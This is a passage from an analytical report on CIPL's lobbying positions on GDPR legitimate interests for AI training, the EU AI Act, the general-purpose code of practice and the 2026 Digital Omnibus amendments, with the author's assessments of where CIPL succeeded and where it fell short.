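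The woman can't use her right to object unless there is a notice she is likely to see. CIPL points out that the right isn't absolute, and that the start-up may refuse if it has compelling grounds that override her interests. Such grounds are hard to imagine before training begins, since removing one person's posts from billions of pages would make no measurable difference to the chatbot. Removal is much harder after training, so an objection is most useful when the start-up announces its plans early.

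A start-up that filtered its data, published its sources and honoured objections before training would have a good chance of passing, while one that copied everything it could reach and only posted a notice on its own website should fail.

If the woman's post had mentioned an illness, passing the three-part test would not be enough, because health data needs one of the separate exceptions. The EDPB thinks *GC and Others*, an EU court ruling on search engines, may help a developer that has collected a small amount of sensitive data by accident, provided it has taken steps to avoid collecting and spreading such data. The EDPB wants developers to decide case by case whether the ruling applies.

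### Consent, the regulators and Article 88c

CIPL considers the obvious alternative, asking people for consent first, unmanageable for very large data sets, and warns that refusals would leave gaps that make models less accurate and less fair. It also argues that people tire of consent requests and seldom understand them, and that companies may stop worrying about safeguards once they have consent. The practical objection is convincing for scraped pages, but weaker when a company trains on its own customers' data. In one of CIPL's examples, an online shop tells new users in a message that it may use their data to train AI, and links to their privacy settings. The shop could ask a yes or no question in the same message. Under legitimate interests, customers have to notice and object, and the company itself weighs its interests against theirs.

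Regulators nevertheless accept legitimate interests as a legal ground. The law firm WSGR describes it as the only ground that seems workable for developers who need very large amounts of data, and says this was the main issue when the Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion in September 2024. The EDPB's opinion that December allowed developers to rely on legitimate interests if they meet all three parts of the test in the particular case. It was stricter about claims that a finished model contains no personal data and so falls outside the GDPR. According to Mondaq's *Data protection and training AI models*, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. By January 2026 the CNIL expected legitimate interests to be the most common ground for AI development, though only with sufficient safeguards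 (*Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, 2026).

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write this position into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package of amendments to EU digital laws. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The balancing test would remain, and companies would have to provide safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. That right goes further than CIPL's position, because it would let the woman on the forum insist that the start-up leave her out. The package would also add an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep it out.

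CIPL argues for greater certainty on the grounds that companies avoid legitimate interests because they fear regulators will reject it. In its December 2025 paper, CIPL asked regulators for clearer guidance and cited the Omnibus as a step towards fixing the law on sensitive data. The EDPB and the EDPS replied to the Commission in February 2026 that Article 88c was unnecessary. Their argument is good, because the EDPB had already confirmed that the ground is available, and the start-up would face much the same assessment with or without the new article. A statute would bind national authorities and courts more firmly than an opinion does, which would be of some help to a company planning an expensive training run, but the company could not learn from it whether its own safeguards were good enough.

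The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree to the change. In July 2026 the EDPB was still applying the GDPR's existing legitimate interests test in its draft guidelines on scraping.

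## What has CIPL asked of AI lawmakers, and what did it get?

A flexible reading of privacy law gives companies only limited help, because governments have also been writing new laws for AI. CIPL has asked them to regulate only the risky uses, let companies choose how they comply, and punish mainly the companies that aren't trying to comply. In the EU, it got much of what it wanted on how companies prove compliance, but less on who decides which uses are risky.

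### Advice first, fines last

CIPL's model for AI law grew out of its views on privacy regulators, which *Regulating for Results* (2017) set out the year before the GDPR took effect. The EU's data protection authorities had some 26 million enterprises to supervise, on budgets that averaged less than €0.41 per citizen, or about €8 per business. The GDPR gave them some 22 tasks and 27 powers without ranking them. CIPL sorted this work into four roles (leader, police officer, complaint-handler and authoriser) and wanted authorities to put leadership first, meaning guidance, advice and frank discussion with companies. They would reserve punishment mainly for conduct that was deliberate, seriously negligent, repeated or particularly serious, and would limit the time they spent on individual complaints.

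This depends on the claim that most organisations try to comply, which CIPL took largely from the work of Christopher Hodges, an academic who had surveyed research on regulation and corporate behaviour. If the claim is true, advice to a thousand willing companies may well prevent more harm than a fine on one. The case for advice is less convincing where breaking the law is profitable, since a company can talk frankly with its regulator and still continue a profitable practice until someone orders it to stop. Complaints are one way to find such companies, and CIPL itself called them a valuable source of intelligence.

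CIPL did want regulators to be better funded, though. It calculated that an annual fee of €20 from each regulated organisation would raise at least €500 million. Bojana Bellamy and Richard Thomas introduced the follow-up paper (CIPL, 2024) as "unashamedly pragmatic".

### A law for high-risk uses only

CIPL (2021) applied the same thinking to AI in March 2021, a month before the European Commission published its draft AI Act. CIPL proposed that the law cover only high-risk uses. A company would screen each use quickly and, if necessary, fully assess the possible harm, the benefits and the drawbacks of not using AI. Uses on an official list would be presumed high-risk, but the company could rebut that presumption.

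CIPL's example was software that detects diabetic eye disease. CIPL thought the software might not be high-risk if it only set the order in which a specialist saw patients, but might be if it diagnosed patients and started treatment without a doctor. However, a patient wrongly placed at the back of the queue could lose some sight while waiting, so a company's argument for an exemption would need close checking.

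For high-risk uses, the law would require companies to work towards outcomes such as fairness and accuracy, but it would not set fixed targets. A system would need regulators' approval in advance only if its risk stayed high despite safeguards, as with facial recognition in public places. Besides lower penalties, companies with good accountability programmes could get rewards such as an advantage in public procurement and more freedom to use data.

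CIPL's *Ten Recommendations for Global AI Regulation* (2023) offered much the same model to every government. CIPL also wanted liability to fall mainly on the party most closely associated with the harm. By that rule, a customer who ignores a developer's contractual ban on a high-risk use should bear the risk. That is fair when the developer doesn't expect the breach, but a developer could also forbid a use it knows is common.

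CIPL has promoted regulatory sandboxes since 2019, partly because they let the regulator learn how a product works before ruling on it. By 2023 it could cite schemes in Britain, Singapore, Norway, Colombia and France, but it gave no evidence that they had made products safer. It also recommended policy prototyping, in which companies try out draft rules before a legislature adopts them. Its main example was again Open Loop, and this time it named Meta as the owner.

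### Rights or risks?

The digital rights group Access Now rejected this approach in a February 2021 article, *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*. It argued that a company assessing risk weighs its own interests against other people's fundamental rights, and has a reason to play the risks down. Access Now said companies must respect those rights however small they believe the risk to be, and lawmakers should ban some uses of AI outright.

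CIPL replies to this kind of argument that people also suffer when nobody uses a helpful system, such as one that predicts disease, and that its approach protects fundamental rights too. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because human rights law allows proportionate limits on most rights. Access Now has a stronger argument about who should weigh risks against benefits, because a job applicant's protection from discrimination shouldn't depend on the employer's estimate of how likely discrimination is.

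The legal scholar Martin Ebers made nearly the opposite criticism of the finished Act. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he supported risk-based law but argued that important parts of the Act aren't risk-based. He wrote that the Act doesn't properly weigh benefits against risks, relies on little empirical evidence, and sorts systems into fixed categories instead of judging each case.

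Natascha Gerlach, CIPL's director of privacy and data policy, had made a similar complaint while the Act was still under negotiation. In *The case of the EU AI Act*, she cited a survey in which 33 to 50% of start-ups thought their technology might count as high-risk, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15%. The start-ups were interpreting an unfinished text, so their answers are better evidence of confusion than of how many systems would be high-risk. Fixed categories also have an advantage over case-by-case judgement, because a rejected job applicant can look up whether the law covers recruitment software without seeing the employer's risk assessment.

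### The AI Act, request by request

In July 2021 CIPL sent the Commission 13 pages of comments on the draft. The table compares eight of its requests with the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

| CIPL's request | The 2024 Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies assess most high-risk systems themselves | Article 43 allows this for all the uses listed in Annex III except biometrics, where a company needs an outside assessor unless it has applied the official standards | Met |
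| Remove or soften the demand for "error-free" and complete data | Article 10(3) requires this only "to the best extent possible" | Met |
| Leave biometric authentication out of the Act, and don't treat remote identification as automatically high-risk | Annex III keeps authentication off the high-risk list, but not outside the Act, and puts remote identification on the list | Partly met |
| Make deployers mainly responsible for general-purpose AI | Article 25 gives the main duties to a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, but Articles 53 and 55 also put duties on the model's maker | Partly met |
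| Put duties on those who control the use of open-source AI, not on its contributors | Articles 2(12) and 53(2) exempt much open-source AI, but not high-risk systems or the models that pose the greatest risks | Partly met |
| Give sandboxes clear rules and incentives, and open them to larger companies | Articles 57 and 58 do this, and protect participants who follow the rules in good faith from fines under the Act; small companies get priority | Met |
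| Make industry a permanent part of the European AI Board | Article 65 gives the seats to member states; Article 67 puts industry in a separate advisory forum | Refused |
| Allow the use of sensitive data to test any AI system for bias | Article 10(5) allowed it only for high-risk systems | Partly met |

These matches don't prove that CIPL influenced the law. Technology companies and trade associations asked for many of the same things, and the Commission had put self-assessment and sandboxes in the draft before CIPL commented on it. CIPL said the draft incorporated several recommendations from its March 2021 paper, but the Commission had probably written most of the text by the time that paper came out. The distinction between biometric identification and authentication came from a Commission white paper of February 2020, which CIPL's submission quotes. However, CIPL may have had some effect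 earlier, because it had responded to that white paper.

CIPL was right about error-free data, because people label much of the data used in machine learning, and even experts disagree about the labels. No data set is complete either, and trying to complete one means collecting more personal information.

On biometrics, CIPL drew a sound distinction between one-to-one matching, which checks that a person is who she claims to be, and one-to-many matching, which searches a database for her identity. It then weakened its case by warning that the rules on remote identification might cover fingerprint readers on phones and office doors, which don't identify anyone at a distance. The final Act is much stricter on police use than CIPL's model. Article 5 bans real-time remote identification in public places for law enforcement, with limited exceptions, while CIPL had suggested that regulators review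 such uses in advance.

CIPL argued that the maker of a general-purpose AI model can't know how every customer will use it. This is true, and it is a good reason to hold a hospital responsible for how it uses a chatbot. But the maker can test the model itself for dangerous flaws before release. If it doesn't, thousands of customers would each have to discover those flaws, and most couldn't fix them.

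Lawmakers also accepted something close to the rebuttable presumption that CIPL proposed in March 2021. Under Article 6(3), a company may conclude that its system isn't high-risk despite belonging to a listed category, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, so it would be very unlikely to help a company that ranks job applicants by their CVs. A company that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

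### The code for general-purpose models

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. In September 2024, CIPL (2024) urged the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, not to make the code prescriptive.

The AI Office's questionnaire listed possible safety measures and asked respondents how much they agreed with each. The measures included third-party audits, whistleblower protections, and safety cases (documented arguments that a model stays within set limits of risk). CIPL left the agree-or-disagree tables blank. It said that the right measures depend on the model and its use, and that it didn't know how to interpret options such as "somewhat agree". The first objection makes sense for some measures, since the maker of an open-source model can't monitor every copy, but it makes little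 sense for whistleblower protections, which employees need whatever kind of model their company makes.

CIPL's written answers were more helpful. It supported guardrails on released models, thorough documentation and techniques that make a model unlearn harmful capabilities. It also wanted the code to set minimum technical standards for all providers, which is hard to reconcile with its request for a code that isn't prescriptive. It suggested guidance on "voluntary" third-party risk assessments and said that any requirement should depend on context. The code published in July 2025 went further. Makers of the most powerful models who sign it agree to have independent evaluators test those models, with some exceptions.

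### The 2026 amendments

By late 2025 the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were behind schedule, and the Commission proposed to delay those rules as part of the Digital Omnibus. CIPL held a workshop on the proposal and made seven sets of recommendations in March 2026 (*Recommendations on the Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The amendments became law that July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

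CIPL wanted fixed dates, because companies can't plan budgets and engineering work around a deadline that depends on when standards are finished. It also wanted at least 12 months between the final standards and the rules taking effect. These requests can conflict if the standards are late, and CIPL didn't say which should take priority. Lawmakers chose fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An employer gets the full 12 months only for standards that were final by 2 December 2026. If a standard is finished in June 2027, the employer has six months unless lawmakers move the date again. CIPL's participants considered six months unrealistic for complex systems.

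CIPL lost the argument over registration. The Commission had proposed that companies using the Article 6(3) exception no longer have to register their systems. CIPL agreed, saying that authorities would struggle to review so many entries and that registration doesn't show that a company manages risk well. The law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states rejected the proposal but simplified the procedure. They were right to keep the requirement. Regulators can see from the register which companies have declared their own systems exempt, and without it few people outside a company would know about that decision and be able to question it.

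The new Article 4a granted the wider permission to use sensitive data that CIPL had sought in 2021. Companies may now use such data to find and correct bias in any AI system, where this is strictly necessary. CIPL also wanted them to be able to keep the data for later checks, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. CIPL has a point, because a company that fixes its recruitment tool in March can't easily check in September whether the bias has returned. But a permanent file on applicants' ethnicity and health would be dangerous if it leaked.

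CIPL's advice was weakest on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. CIPL agreed that the law must deal with such images, but wanted any ban to separate general tools from systems deliberately designed or marketed for abuse. A general image generator that readily undressed real women in photographs might then have escaped the ban, as long as its maker hadn't intended this. The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 also covers systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has no reasonable safeguards, so makers of general tools can comply by adding them.

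CIPL's position on data protection authorities has also shifted. In 2021 it wanted them to lead wherever AI involved personal data or affected people's rights. In 2026 it reported its participants' view that involving them in every sandbox project could cause delays, and that their formal role could be limited to projects with complex GDPR questions. The shift is only partial, since the participants were thinking particularly of projects where personal data is marginal, and CIPL left the idea out of its formal recommendation. But someone has to decide whether a project's GDPR questions are complex, and a data protection authority is better placed to do that than the company. The European Union kept these authorities involved whenever a sandbox project processes personal data, though only to supervise that processing.

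CIPL did better on AI agents. It had opposed a separate legal category for them, arguing that the existing definition of an AI system already covers software that acts on its own. The amendments don't define agents, and the term "Agentic AI" appears only in a list of codes showing which technologies an outside assessor is qualified to check. CIPL also asked for a properly funded AI Office. The amended Act includes a promise of "adequate resources" but no sum, and leaves the decision to the EU's budget process.

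### Outside the EU

CIPL has also answered consultations on AI policy in Brazil, Britain and the United States, and its ten recommendations draw on that work. Its advice varies mostly with the laws a country already has. In Europe, it asks regulators to interpret privacy law more flexibly. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and CIPL considers such a law an important foundation for regulating AI. Individual states are making their own rules, and CIPL commented twice in 2026 on Colorado's planned rules for automated decisions. CIPL also recommends the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and suggested it to the EU as a way to work around the lack of global standards.

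CIPL opposes creating a single AI regulator. Britain has an alternative in its Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has permanent staff and lets existing regulators issue joint guidance and work together on algorithms.

Singapore comes closest to what CIPL wants. Its Model AI Governance Framework is voluntary, and CIPL recommends it as a model for companies' own programmes. The government also runs a data sandbox, where companies help test policies on transparency and consent.
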